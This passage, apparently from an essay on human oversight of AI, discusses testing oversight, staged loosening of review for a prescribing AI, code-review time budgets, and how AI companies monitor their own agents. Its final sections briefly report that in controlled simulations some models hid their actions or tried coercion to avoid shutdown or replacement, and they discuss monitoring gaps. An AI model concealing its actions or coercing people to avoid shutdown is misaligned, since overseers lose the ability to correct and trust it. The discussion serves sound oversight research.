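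Some requirements are also hard to test, however much an organisation spends. To plant an error, the tester must know the right answer. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so there may be no single right answer to test against. Such tests also miss the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

The reply therefore answers only part of Green's objection. The two sides mostly agree on that part, since Green also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. For a system that makes checkable errors, such as misread X-rays, a good test of oversight would remove much of the worry about false reassurance. It would not settle whether a court should use a score to decide who stays in prison, because people could have good reasons to object to such scores even if judges caught every miscalculation.

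### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also reduce review as it gains experience with a system. Suppose a clinic introduces an AI system that prescribes acne creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

The physicians' causal power shrinks at each stage. At first they can stop a bad prescription, but then they can only correct it, after the patient may have started the treatment. In the last stage, most patients' prescriptions get no human review, and the physicians are doing what Gaube and colleagues would call systemic oversight. This seems a sensible way to save doctors' time for acne creams, but it would be much harder to defend for drugs that can do serious harm in a few days.

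The early stages are less likely to reveal the AI's rarer mistakes. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, but a 92% chance among the first 500. The second stage, in which decisions are reviewed after the fact, is therefore important. The physician also has to notice the fault, and may by then be used to approving good prescriptions.

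The weekly sample is slower to reveal faults. If the AI treated 200 patients a week and physicians checked 20 of them, a fault that affected one patient a week would take about ten weeks, on average, to appear in the sample. The physicians could shorten the delay by choosing part of the sample from riskier patients, such as those who take other medicines, and the rest at random.

Whether looser review is justified depends on how many of the AI's prescriptions the physicians had to change and whether later patients resemble the earlier ones, not just on the number of patients. If the developer updates the AI after the 500th patient, the first 500 reviews are weaker evidence about the new version, so a cautious clinic would return to closer checks for a while.

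### Twice as much code

Software companies can face the time-budget problem on a larger scale, because AI can write code much faster than people can read it. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to double the number of code changes they propose, and the share that the firm later undoes does not rise.

If the number of changes doubled but the share reversed stayed the same, that would be encouraging, since a collapse in quality would probably raise that share. But the number of reversals would still double, and the same reviewers working the same hours would have half as much time for each change.

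The share of reverted changes also reflects only faults that someone noticed and thought worth undoing. The invented figures below show how this share could stay the same while the software got much worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 40 | 160 |
| Faulty changes noticed and reverted | 20 | 40 |
| Share of all changes reverted | 2% | 2% |
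| Faulty changes left in the software | 20 | 120 |

The share would also stay unchanged if the code were as good as before, or if automated tests caught the faults that reviewers no longer had time to find. To find out which was true, the firm could ask experienced developers to spend an hour each on a random sample of accepted changes, half from before the increase and half from after, without telling them which were which.

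### AI companies overseeing their own models

AI companies also have to oversee the models they develop and use themselves. This is harder when the models are agents, which act through tools instead of only producing text. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a small misunderstanding by an agent can alter data, change permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse. They would let the agent propose actions but have a separate system decide whether to allow them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

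When many agents interact, people may be unable to oversee them in real time. Gaube and colleagues suggest that developers might also need to build limits into such systems before anyone uses them.

Suppose a company can switch off its agents within minutes, but takes two months to notice that one of them has been altering customers' records. During those two months, the company has causal power but lacks epistemic access, so it can stop the agent but does not know that it should. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day also leaves far more to check than a person could read, so the company has to choose what to examine, like the overseer with 240 outputs.

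A company that oversees its own product has conflicting duties, like the personnel manager who checks the fairness of rankings. Its staff may want to find problems, but finding a serious one could delay a model that the company wants to sell. Outside reviewers help if they have enough access. Kasneci and Kasneci note that black-box access, which lets auditors query a model and see its outputs but not its inner workings, may be too little for a rigorous audit.

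In controlled simulations, some advanced models have hidden what they were doing or tried coercion to avoid shutdown or replacement. These results do not show how often models do this in ordinary use, but they suggest that a model that behaves well in tests under one kind of oversight may not do so under another, with different tools or weaker monitoring. A company therefore needs to test its oversight under the conditions in which people will use the model.

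Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long an organisation takes on average to detect a failure and recover from it. An AI company could stage harmless rule-breaking in its own systems, without warning the people who monitor them, and record how long those people take to notice. Publishing the results would give outsiders better grounds to trust or doubt the company's monitoring.
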